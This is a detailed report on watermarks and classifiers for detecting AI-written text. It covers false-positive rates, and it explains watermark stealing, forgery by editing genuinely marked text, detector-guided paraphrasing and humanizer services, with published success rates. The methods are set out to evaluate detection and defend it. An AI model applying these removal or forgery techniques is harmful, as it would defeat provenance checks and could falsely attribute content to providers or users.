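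Replacing a quarter of the words in a 300-word passage by hand means finding about 75 synonyms, which is tedious, but a paraphrasing program can do it at once. In 2023, DIPPER's heaviest rewriting still left the green-list watermark detectable in 57% of passages. That watermark used a window of one token and favoured its words more strongly than the companies' watermarks do, which lowered the quality of the text somewhat. The companies gave up some of that robustness so that their text would read as if it had no watermark.

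### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose that people wrote 9,500 of 10,000 essays, each about 400 tokens long, and that ChatGPT wrote the other 500 with the watermark on. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 95 of the human essays, whatever the ChatGPT users do.

| Words replaced | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
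| None | 92% | 460 | 95 | 17% |
| 10% | 66% | 330 | 95 | 22% |
| 25% | 17% | 85 | 95 | 53% |

If half of the 500 essays came from another company's model, whose watermark OpenAI's detector can't find, about 69% of the flags in the last row would be wrong.

The provider can lower the false positive rate to 0.1%, which leaves nine or ten false flags. By the same rough calculation as before, the detector would still find about 74% of the unedited essays, and only about 3% of its flags would be wrong. But it would find only about 4% of essays with a quarter of their words replaced. The stricter threshold makes the watermark fairly good evidence against people who copy and paste, but nearly useless against people who edit that much.

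A correct detection can also lead to a wrong accusation. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries a watermark, because Claude chose every word. An essay that a student wrote in Polish and had Claude translate would therefore carry the same mark as an essay that Claude wrote. Content ID had a similar limit, because it could recognise a song but couldn't tell who owned it. Proofreading is less of a problem, since a few corrected commas and verbs are usually too little for a detector to find.

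### Comparing the companies' figures

Mistral reports that it found the watermark in 91–95% of unedited 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's detection rate was lower, at 80% with a 1% false positive rate, but the results are not directly comparable because the two companies tested different models on different text, and Mistral's passages were longer. The companies also had to decide how much variety their answers could lose, and a watermark that removes more variety is easier to detect.

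An outside test of textGrain shows how much these conditions matter. If the scores follow a normal curve, OpenAI's detection rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about 53% at 0.1%. Sander and colleagues detected 89% at 0.1%, also on 200-token passages, using answers to everyday questions from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The method, the length and the false positive rate were the same, so most of the 36-percentage-point difference must come from the model, the subject and the strength of the watermark. The difference is almost as large as the one between OpenAI's and Mistral's figures after the same adjustment.

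Comparisons within one experiment are fairer, but the watermarks' designers run them, and each company's watermark came first or joint first in its own test. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral found that Keyrings beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's TextSeal2 when all of them reduced variety by the same amount. Meta's researchers found TextSeal2 about as good as textGrain in ordinary use and better when the provider uses a common method of speeding up its model.

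The speed-up, called speculative decoding, has a large effect on detection. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and replaces those it rejects. The replacements, about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, often lose their connection to the key. The table gives the share of 200-token answers that Sander and colleagues detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with all the watermarks set to reduce variety by the same amount.

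| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The differences in the first column are within the margin of error. OpenAI's own method of combining textGrain with speculative decoding raised the 67% to 84% but made generation about 5% less efficient. How a company runs its model may therefore matter more for detection than which watermark it chooses.

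All of these tests used open models in a laboratory. Almost nobody outside the companies can measure how the deployed watermarks perform, because access to most of the detectors is restricted. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

### A theoretical comparison after editing

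Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee ask how much editing each design can survive in principle. They describe a text of *n* tokens by two quantities. The share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing is about *n*^(−*p*), and the probability that the model gives to anything but its first choice is about *n*^(−*q*). As texts grow longer, detection is possible under these conditions:

textGrain: *p* + *q* < 1/2

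Gumbel sampling: 2*p* + *q* < 1

The two limits are the same when *q* is 0 and the model has plenty of choice, but they differ for predictable text. For example, if the model is 97.5% sure of each next token in a 10,000-token text, *q* is 0.4, and the limit for *p* is 0.1 for textGrain and 0.3 for Gumbel sampling. Detecting textGrain would require about 40% of the tokens to keep their mark, while detecting Gumbel sampling would require only about 6%. The theorem describes what happens as texts become very long and ignores constant factors, so these percentages illustrate the gap but don't predict any real detector's performance.

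Gumbel sampling has this advantage only with a more sophisticated detector. If the detector just adds up the scores, as in the example with "quiet" and "silent", Gumbel sampling has the same limit as textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that the weakness comes from textGrain's fixed number of columns, not from preserving variety itself, and that adding columns as texts grow longer would reduce it. OpenAI plans to open-source textGrain, which would let others test such changes.

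### Repeated phrases and false positives

Like most theory on this subject, that analysis assumes an independent random draw at every position. PhotoDNA and NeuralHash matched different faces far more often than the length of their hashes suggested, largely because the parts of a hash varied together. Repetition could similarly make a watermark detector flag unwatermarked text more often than the theory predicts. A report may use the name "European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights" many times. With a three-token window, all but the first few tokens of the name have the same window each time and therefore the same score. If those scores happen to be high, the detector counts the same coincidence each time the name appears.

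If a 400-token human text repeats an eight-token phrase, five of the phrase's tokens get the same score each time. A score repeated *r* times adds *r*² to the variance of the total, whereas *r* independent scores would add only *r*. A threshold calculated as if the scores were independent is therefore too low.

| Times the phrase appears | True false positive rate with a nominal rate of 1% |
|---|---|
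| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 12% |

In the last row, the phrase makes up about a third of the text, which is rare in essays but not in contracts or song lyrics. Sander and colleagues note that windows also repeat often in computer code.

The remedy is to count each combination of window and token only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended this for green lists, and Sander and colleagues do it for Gumbel sampling. This discards some evidence in repetitive text but brings the false-positive rate back to the calculated one.

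Similar texts cause much less trouble for a keyed watermark than similar faces did for perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar codes, so its errors cluster among pictures that look alike. A keyed function gives unrelated numbers to "close the library" and "shut the library", so a student who writes in a plain style or makes the same points as everyone else is no more likely than others to set off the detector. This is an advantage over semantic watermarks, whose false positives cluster among texts with similar meanings.

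Errors can still cluster where people use exactly the same words. Suppose two students each write 200 tokens, including the same 100-token quotation. Half of their token scores are identical, so their total scores have a correlation of about 0.5. If the detector wrongly flags one student, the chance that it also flags the other is about 13% instead of 1%. Each student's risk of a false flag is still 1%, but a teacher who sees two flags in one class might wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Leaving quotations out of the test would avoid the problem.

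### Removal tools

Later in August, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he said could remove the watermark from Claude's text. The research centre CREATe reported his claim but no measurements. When Anthropic announced the watermark, it had not yet released a detector, so outsiders had no direct way to check whether such a tool worked. They could at most test it on SynthID-Text with their own key. That test would be informative, but the setup might not match Anthropic's version.

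How well a tool removes the watermark depends on how much of the text it changes. A program that only strips out invisible characters has no effect, because the watermark doesn't add any. One that swaps a few words weakens the mark, but by OpenAI's figures the text has to lose about a quarter of its words before detection becomes unlikely. A program that has a model that doesn't watermark its output rewrite the whole text should remove the mark almost entirely, but such a program is an ordinary paraphraser, which people had before the watermark existed.

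In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson concedes that people can remove such watermarks with a little extra work. Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrites every sentence by hand, but not if another model does it, because a machine then chose all the words in both versions.

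Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who pass on a model's output unchanged, and to do little against careful rewriting. Facebook's experience with the Christchurch video suggests that there can be many such people, since its filter blocked more than 1.2 million uploads in a day. But many of those uploaders had no easy way to disguise the video, whereas a chatbot user can disguise a text by asking another chatbot to reword it.

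## Forged watermarks and access to detectors

Forging a watermark means putting a provider's mark on text that its model did not write. It is the text counterpart of engineering a hash collision between images, as researchers did with NeuralHash. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its image watermark, describes the danger as wrongly attributing incriminating content. For example, someone could put a company's mark on dangerous medical advice, and the company's own detector would then attribute the advice to the company's model. Human review can catch a false hash match when the picture is harmless, but it would not expose the forged watermark.

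Implicating a particular user is harder, because a watermark need not identify who requested the text. Anthropic's watermark contains no customer identity, according to InfoQ (2026), but other designs include a user number. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) limits how often such a mark identifies the wrong user by chance, and its decoder gives no answer when the evidence is weak. Its proof covers only text that the scheme generated, so it does not protect against forgery. If a customer publishes a marked press release and someone else adds a libel to it, the altered text may still carry the customer's number.

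A forger can learn the watermark's pattern from a model's outputs, edit text that already has a genuine mark, or use a detector's results as a guide.

### Learning the pattern from outputs

Someone who collects enough text with a green-list watermark can estimate which words the key favours in each context by comparing the text's word frequencies with those of ordinary text. They can then make their own model favour the same words without learning the key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated this process and tested it on five green-list variants in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024).

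They collected 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. They had no access to a detector. A forgery counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated its quality highly enough and a detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate flagged it as watermarked. Against a watermark variant that earlier researchers had considered safe, 80% to 87% of texts from their main attacking model succeeded. These texts included answers to harmful requests, most of which the watermarked model would probably have refused.

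The same knowledge helps an attacker remove a watermark. On texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, the paraphraser DIPPER removed this variant's watermark at most 3% of the time, but 76% to 90% of the time when Jovanović and colleagues steered it away from the favoured words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' argument that a watermark survives paraphrasing if the text is long enough is therefore much weaker when the attacker has studied the model's output.

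A longer window makes the pattern harder to learn. The 30,000 responses contain at most 24 million tokens, which, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, gives up to 480 examples for the average one-token window. But there are 125 trillion possible three-token windows, and most would never appear. The variant that researchers had considered safe looks at three preceding tokens but lets at most one of them affect each choice, so the attacker needs fewer examples. When all three affected each choice, forgery still succeeded 54% to 77% of the time, probably because common phrases recur. But in that setting, DIPPER alone removed the watermark from 71% to 92% of the long texts.

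### Follow-up attacks on SynthID-Text

The companies' watermarks use keyed sampling, which those experiments did not test. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that stealing does not work on a strictly unbiased watermark. Keyed sampling is unbiased when averaged over all possible keys, but a company may use one key for a long time. Under that key, the same window always favours the same words, so there is still a pattern to learn.

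An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, tried to learn a watermark's pattern by training a small model on about 10,000 watermarked outputs. The small model picked up part of the pattern, which they isolated by comparing the model before and after training and then imposed on an unmarked model. Against SynthID-Text, 80% to 87% of their forgeries on creative-writing prompts passed as watermarked, at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%. On book reports, only 1% to 8% passed.

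Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because in the same creative-writing tests the detector flagged 2% of unmarked texts from one model and 10% from another, 20 to 100 times the nominal rate. On book reports, it flagged 2% to 3% of unmarked texts, so the forgeries there did little or no better than chance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, also used 10,000 outputs. In one test, their forgeries had an average SynthID-Text score of 0.505, compared with 0.584 for genuine marked text and about 0.5 for unmarked text. Their method was better at removing marks than forging them, though ordinary paraphrasing accounted for most of the removal. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 7% to 19% of texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, and in 1% to 4% when DIPPER also used the stolen pattern.

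They also forged green-list watermarks, and 36% to 48% of the forged texts passed at the 1% rate. With Jovanović's method, only 6% to 19% passed in these tests, far below its original results, so success depends heavily on the set-up.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tried watermark stealing on TextSeal, Meta's version of Gumbel sampling with two keys. They could forge most texts when the window was two tokens long, but at most 3% when it was three. OpenAI's results for replaced words fit either window length, so they don't show whether this attack would work on textGrain. A company can lengthen the window, but ordinary editing will then weaken the watermark more.

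### Editing text with a genuine mark

The easiest way to forge a watermarked text is to edit one that already has the watermark. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in text with a green-list watermark so that it became false or meant the opposite. The detector still identified about 94% of the edited texts as watermarked. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found 92 fluent but wrong. In a separate example, a watermarked biography of Alan Turing kept the same watermark score after five changes that, among other things, made him American and gave the wrong dates.

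They also inserted abusive words at random places in text with three different watermarks. The inserted words could typically add more than a fifth to a text's original length before the detector failed to find the watermark.

Keyed sampling has the same weakness. Inserting "not" into a 400-token text whose watermark uses a three-token window spoils the counts of only the next three tokens, less than 1% of the evidence. Any watermark that survives honest corrections will also survive this edit, and the more robust it is, the more a forger can change. As with semantic watermarks, a positive result therefore doesn't prove that the model made any particular statement in the text.

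The attacker needs only one output and no knowledge of the watermark. A provider that kept the original could show what the attacker had changed, but it would have to store every output, which raises the privacy problems again.

### Using a detector as a guide

An attacker with access to a detector can forge a watermark by trying several words at each step and keeping those that raise the detector's score. When the detector returned its score, Pang and colleagues forged two green-list watermarks 98% of the time and Kuditipudi and colleagues' keyed-sampling watermark 85% of the time. This took about three queries per token, or 600 for a 200-token text. Choosing words that lowered the score removed the watermarks 96% to 100% of the time.

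Milis and colleagues measured how much different levels of detector access help an attacker. The attacker had no detector, a detector that returned only yes or no, or a detector that showed every token's score. They watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens from a small open model, and used human-written answers for the forgery tests. The table gives the attacks' success rates against TextSeal's two-key method at a false positive rate of 0.1%, assuming the detector exposes both keys.

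| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Every token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

A single score for the whole text is nearly as useful to an attacker as separate scores for the tokens, because the attacker can compare the scores with and without a given word. With only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker mainly learns when to stop editing. Even that adds little for someone willing to have the whole text reworded, since paraphrasers from two other model families removed the mark from about 99% of texts without access to a detector.

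The low forgery rates for yes-or-no answers apply to a single attempt. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one unmarked text in 1,000 passes as watermarked by chance. A forger who submits 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

### Who should be able to check a text?

If only the provider and its chosen partners can use a detector, attackers get no help from it, but a student whom it flags can't test the result. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that if the detector is published, nobody has to trust the provider about false positives. It also notes that a provider could still sell unmarked text to selected customers, which a public detector would not reveal.

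EU law requires the companies to offer detection, so they face this question now. OpenAI already has a public detection tool for its images and audio, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI warns that a file may have come from its models even if the tool finds no signal.

An online detector exposes less to attackers than a hash function stored on every phone. Anyone who extracted NeuralHash could test pictures privately as often as they liked, whereas the operator of an online detector sees each query and can slow or block a user. But Apple's design hid whether a picture had matched, while a public text detector shows everyone the result, so attackers can check whether their attack worked. If the operator let people download the whole detector, it could no longer see or limit their queries.

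### Publishing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise. TextSeal marks each token with one of two keys, chosen at random. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then run a weaker test, while the provider tests for both keys.

An attacker who follows the public detector changes mainly the public half of the signal. The provider can look for this imbalance by calculating

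*T* = public score − private score

In untampered text, each token's contribution to *T* is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider randomly flips these signs thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces an imbalance this large.

Suppose a forger starts with 200 unmarked tokens. Each key's score should average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. The forger raises the public score to 270, five standard deviations above chance. The sum of the two scores is now about 470 instead of 400, and their difference is about 70 instead of zero. Both have a standard deviation of 20, so both are 3.5 standard deviations above chance, which exceeds the threshold of about 3.1 for a 0.1% false positive rate. A forgery strong enough to pass the provider's main test will therefore usually fail the tampering test.

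Random variation lets some forgeries through. If a forgery has probability *p* of passing the main test, it has probability of about 1 − *p* of escaping the tampering test. The two results are roughly independent, so its chance of doing both is

*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 25%

The best ordinary attack in the experiments succeeded 23% of the time. A more careful attacker watches the public score and stops at a chosen point. A high private score then helps on both tests, so the same approximation gives a maximum success rate of about 50%. The best attack of this kind succeeded 45% of the time.

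Milis and colleagues conclude that detection could be public because the added risk is "real but bounded". This is reasonable for a detector that returns only yes or no, since the careful forgeries needed the detector's scores. But the researchers are from Meta and tested mainly Meta's own design on open models, so outside tests would be useful.

The compromise also makes the public detector less sensitive. It found the mark in 91% of full-length answers, compared with 98% for the provider's test. When only the first 100 tokens were tested, those rates fell to 25% and 58%. If the provider also runs the tampering test, it wrongly flags about 0.2% of unmarked text instead of 0.1%. A forgery that fools the public detector will keep fooling it, so anyone harmed by the forgery still needs the provider to expose it.

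Sander and colleagues extend the idea in TextSeal2, which can merge any number of keys, so a provider could give each outside checker a separate one. The provider's own test stays as strong, but each single-key test becomes weaker. With four merged keys, a checker holding one of them would need roughly four times as much text as if the watermark used only one key.

### Query limits and less precise answers

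If a detector allowed 20 queries a day, Pang's 600-query forgery would take a month, but a teacher with 120 essays would need six days to check them. Attackers can get around the limit by opening many accounts, so Pang and colleagues also recommend checking users' identities, which makes the detector less open.

They also tested adding random noise to the detector's score. The noise depends on the text and a secret key, so submitting the same text again returns the same score and an attacker can't average the noise away. In one test, this cut the success rate of forgery from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise works less well against removal, because even nearly random word choices weaken a mark. An attacker could also change several words at once to shift the score by more than the noise, but this would take many more queries.

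A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker less information but hides how strong the evidence is. A student whose essay barely crosses the threshold gets the same answer as one who copied everything. Milis and colleagues suggest deciding results close to the threshold by a coin toss, but they did not test this. It might frustrate an attacker, but no university should treat a result decided this way as evidence.

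### Changing the key

Using several keys gives an attacker less text from which to learn each one. Pang and colleagues found that watermark stealing succeeded 91% of the time against one green-list key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven. But several keys make another removal attack possible. Each key favours different words, so asking a model to continue the same text many times largely cancels out their effects and reveals the probabilities the model would assign without a watermark. This attack removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven.

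Mistral's Keyrings also uses several sets of keys, so the same attack may work on it in principle. But the attack requires many queries to the model for each text, and an ordinary paraphraser is much cheaper.

A provider can instead use one key at a time and replace it regularly. Phan and colleagues point out that the provider must keep the old keys to check old texts. If it changed the key every month for three years, the detector would have 36 keys to try. At a false positive rate of 0.1% for each key, about 3.5% of unmarked texts would match at least one. Knowing when someone wrote a text would reduce the number of keys to try. Stricter thresholds would also reduce false positives, but they would make the detector miss more marked text.

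If an old key leaks, a new one protects only later output. Anyone with the old key could forge text that appears to date from when that key was in use, which would also cast doubt on genuine marks from that time. Changing keys does not stop someone from editing genuine watermarked text.

### Signatures that anyone can check

With a digital signature, the provider signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with a public key that does not help them produce new signatures. Researchers have designed watermarks that hide such a signature in a model's choice of words, so a public detector would not enable forgery.

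A signature needs much more room than a simple mark, though. A common type has 512 bits, so a text that can carry one bit per token would need 512 tokens to hold it. Milis and colleagues explain that one such design works only if a stretch of the text survives unbroken, and that a more robust one is impractical for predictable text. They know of no method that is robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

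A signature differs from a robust watermark in the same way that a cryptographic hash differs from a perceptual one. Changing one word can invalidate a signature, which exposes the altered Turing biography but also makes the signature trivial to remove. Pang and colleagues therefore suggest using both. If the watermark survives and the signature doesn't, a reader knows that someone has changed the text, but not whether they corrected a comma or reversed a claim.

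In another cryptographic method, described by Phan and colleagues, a provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the watermark key. An accused student would no longer have to trust the provider's calculation. But a correctly run detector can still produce a false positive or detect a forged watermark, so the proof wouldn't show that the student had cheated.

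## AI-text classifiers against paraphrasing tools

An AI-text classifier works without help from the company that runs the model, but without a key or an inserted signal, it relies on differences between how people and machines write. Those differences change whenever a company releases a new model or users adopt a new rewriting tool, so its developers have to keep retraining it.

### Probability scores and trained classifiers

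Some classifiers rely on a language model's probabilities, like DetectGPT, which light rewording by DIPPER mostly defeated. Binoculars, introduced in 2024, uses two models to correct for unusual subjects. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse keeper who teaches algebra to gulls, a model that hasn't seen the request gives "algebra" and "gulls" low probabilities, and the story may look human. Binoculars calculates

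score = *S* / *E*

*S* is the average surprise of the story's tokens, where a token with probability *p* has a surprise of −ln *p*. *E* is the average surprise expected if a second model had chosen the tokens. An odd subject raises both numbers. A machine-written story might have an *S* of 2.4 and an *E* of 3.0, for a score (*S*/*E*) of 0.8. A person tends to choose less predictable words on the same subject, so *S* might be 3.3 and the score 1.1. The program flags texts with low scores.

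A trained classifier learns from examples to tell AI text from human text. According to Rubyan's *The Slop Janitor Cometh*, a blog post critical of the detection company Pangram, the company trains its model on millions of documents, including AI imitations of human texts. If a text and its imitation have the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in style. Pangram also uses hard-negative mining, searching human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags and training it on those.

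Turnitin, which many universities already used to check for plagiarism, sells a trained classifier too. GPTZero's design is less clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as measuring how surprising the words are and how much that varies across the text, while Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, call it a trained classifier. Both descriptions may be correct, because a classifier can use such measurements as inputs.

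### The detectors of 2023 and non-native writers

In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that found 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 5% of 10,000 documents are AI-written, a detector with those rates makes 130 correct flags and 855 false ones, so 87% of its flags are wrong. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July.

The same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but made far fewer mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because learners use common words and simple sentences, which a language model can easily predict. The result is still cited in the debate about universities, for example in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026). *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026)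 presents the 61% as evidence against detectors in general, but the figure is for detectors from 2023.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, at least for the best products. It is harder to tell whether the bias has gone, because the main independent tests of 2025 and 2026 don't give separate error rates for non-native writers. One smaller study, summarised by Academic Jobs, did include learners' essays among its 192 texts. Turnitin classified 61% of all the texts correctly and Originality.ai 69%. Those overall results are poor, but they don't show whether the detectors did worse on the learners' essays than on the other texts.

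Detectors now seem to flag a different kind of writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) found that research abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher on both Pangram and GPTZero. Such writing is nearly the opposite of a learner's plain English. The correlation may partly reflect how one AI model writes, since the study pooled human abstracts with AI rewrites. But it suggests that learners who have a chatbot polish their essays may now be more likely to be flagged than those who leave them plain.

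### Accuracy on unaltered text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas then adjusted each detector's threshold to keep its false positive rate within a chosen limit. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four models.

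| Limit on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7–99.95% | 86.3–99.6% | 97.1–99.8% |
| 0.5% | 99.65–99.9% | 77.0–99.2% | 0% |

GPTZero apparently gave about 0.7% of the human passages its highest score, so it could meet the stricter limit only with a threshold that flagged nothing.

Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on 495 passages written by 99 human authors before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When newer models wrote about the same subjects from a short prompt, the detectors caught nearly every passage.

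Pangram puts its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, according to 404 Media. Independent tests are consistent with that rate but too small to confirm it. At its usual threshold, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 passages in the Chicago study, none of Epoch AI's 495, and none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that Karr and colleagues tested. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* also reports no false positives among 278 answers that students wrote before ChatGPT. If these 3,071 texts were independent and typical, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 texts with no false positives.

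Short texts are more difficult. Even Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words in the Chicago study.

### After a humanizer

A humanizer is a service that rewrites AI text so that detectors no longer flag it. Monthly leaderboards now compare 11 to 14 of these services and publish scores from several commercial detectors, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026).

Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a paraphrasing tool. The table shows average detection rates for news articles of about 460 words, apparently at each detector's best threshold.

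| Detector | False positive rate | Unaltered | After StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 99.3% | 53.2% |

StealthGPT sometimes changed the facts. In one published example, its rewrite of an AI-written story about a bill that failed in North Dakota's senate put the blame on "a recent court loss", which was not in the original.

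A year later, Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame got a very different result for Pangram. They had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each of the 306 older abstracts or write a new one from the article. They then put all the AI versions through another humanizer, Undetectable AI. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged.

| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
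| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by Gemini from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Polished by Gemini with the article as context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All AI versions after Undetectable AI | 1.5% | 4.0% |

There were no false positives among the 306 originals, so the true false-positive rate for such abstracts was probably below 1%. Nearly all abstracts from 2023 to 2025 also escaped detection after rewriting.

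The two studies used different humanizers, different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text, and humanizer developers had another year to adapt between the studies. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been useless to their authors. Jabarian and Imas had warned that their results would not last. A detection rate after rewriting applies to the detector, tool and time tested, and a university can't assume it will hold next term.

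The Notre Dame results also suggest that detectors can flag honest users more often than dishonest ones. Someone who wrote an abstract and had Gemini polish it was much more likely to be flagged than someone who had Gemini write the whole abstract and then used a humanizer. The polishing was fairly heavy, though, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. A university that forbids such rewriting would consider many of those flags correct.

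Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 27% of those in theology but only 2% of those in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. Theologians' ordinary style can't fully explain the higher rate in theology, since Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts.

AI text can evade detectors without a humanizer. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. The news site Indicator found that Pangram often missed AI text that rhymed or repeated itself. Of 588 samples designed to exploit this, 86% passed as human. Indicator's reporter was still fairly impressed by how well Pangram withstood other attacks.

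Free detectors do worse. *Humanized but Still True?* tested five of them on outputs of commercial humanizers and on similar rewrites from an open model. Only one, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, reached an AUROC above 0.8 in separating human text from rewrites by current models.

A high score on RAID, the best-known public benchmark, is little evidence that a detector can catch text from a 2026 model after a 2026 humanizer. *RAID* (Dugan, 2024) describes a collection of more than six million AI texts with 11 kinds of alteration, which easily fooled the 12 detectors tested. Vendors now advertise high scores on it. GPTZero claims to detect 95.7% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and Trinka (2026), which sells a rival detector, announced in July that its detector ranked first for academic text, even after alteration. But the benchmark's texts come from 11 old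 models, including GPT-2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 (*GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, 2025), and many of the alterations are crude, such as misspellings and extra spaces.

### Paraphrasing guided by a detector

A humanizer's developers can use a detector to improve their product. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* tests a simple form of this, in which a detector scores the paraphraser's likely next words and the program keeps the one that looks most human. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate when an old OpenAI classifier guided the paraphrasing.

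| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI classifier itself | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The attack transferred to every detector, regardless of which of four classifiers guided it. The researchers explain this by saying that good detectors all learn roughly the same features of human writing, so text that one classifies as human will also be classified as human by the others. That is plausible for classifiers, but a watermark detector doesn't learn those features. Ordinary paraphrasing caused most of the watermark's loss, and the guided version may have removed more simply because it chose less predictable words.

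Most of these detectors were weak before the attack. RADAR, whose developers had trained it to resist paraphrasing, detected only one in eight unaltered AI texts. The test included no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show that the same paraphrases would get past Pangram or Turnitin. GPT-4o rated 87% of the guided paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality.

Ordinary paraphrasing can make AI text easier to recognise. A simple paraphrase raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.87. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small language model raised or maintained the AUROC of every detector tested. The paraphraser is also a language model and leaves its own traces, so removing the first model's style helps evade detection only if the new style doesn't look machine-written.

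Stronger attacks exist, but they can be expensive. Dhingra and Pruthi's attack reduced Pangram 4's detection rate from 77% to 24%, but raised the cost of an answer by up to 30 times.

### Training on rewritten text

Detector vendors responded to humanizers by training on their output. In *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), Pangram's staff studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and found that many existing detectors missed their output. They trained a classifier on rewritten text and report that it also detected text from humanizers outside its training data and withstood a paraphraser they had trained to defeat it. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the StealthGPT results suggest this approach worked for a time.

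Retraining a detector works best against attacks its developers already know. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), a retrained detector stopped the previous year's winning attack, but new attacks that produced text unlike its training data still mostly succeeded. *PADBen* (2025) found that detectors with over 90% accuracy on direct AI output failed badly on text that a model had paraphrased several times.

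Detectors that catch more rewritten text also tend to flag more human text. Pangram writes that some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they produce more false positives. In *A brief update*, Mills, a teacher, describes a jump in flagged essays in autumn 2025 and wonders whether a change to Turnitin's paraphrase detection caused false positives. The jump may instead have come from more students using AI.

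Robustness tests can miss this problem because researchers usually paraphrase only the AI texts, although people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and rewriting tools. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors on altered versions of both AI and human texts. The apparent improvements under attack disappeared, and in the worst case a detector misclassified all of the altered human texts. A detector that has learned to recognise a rewriting tool may flag any text edited with that tool as AI-generated, even if a person wrote it.

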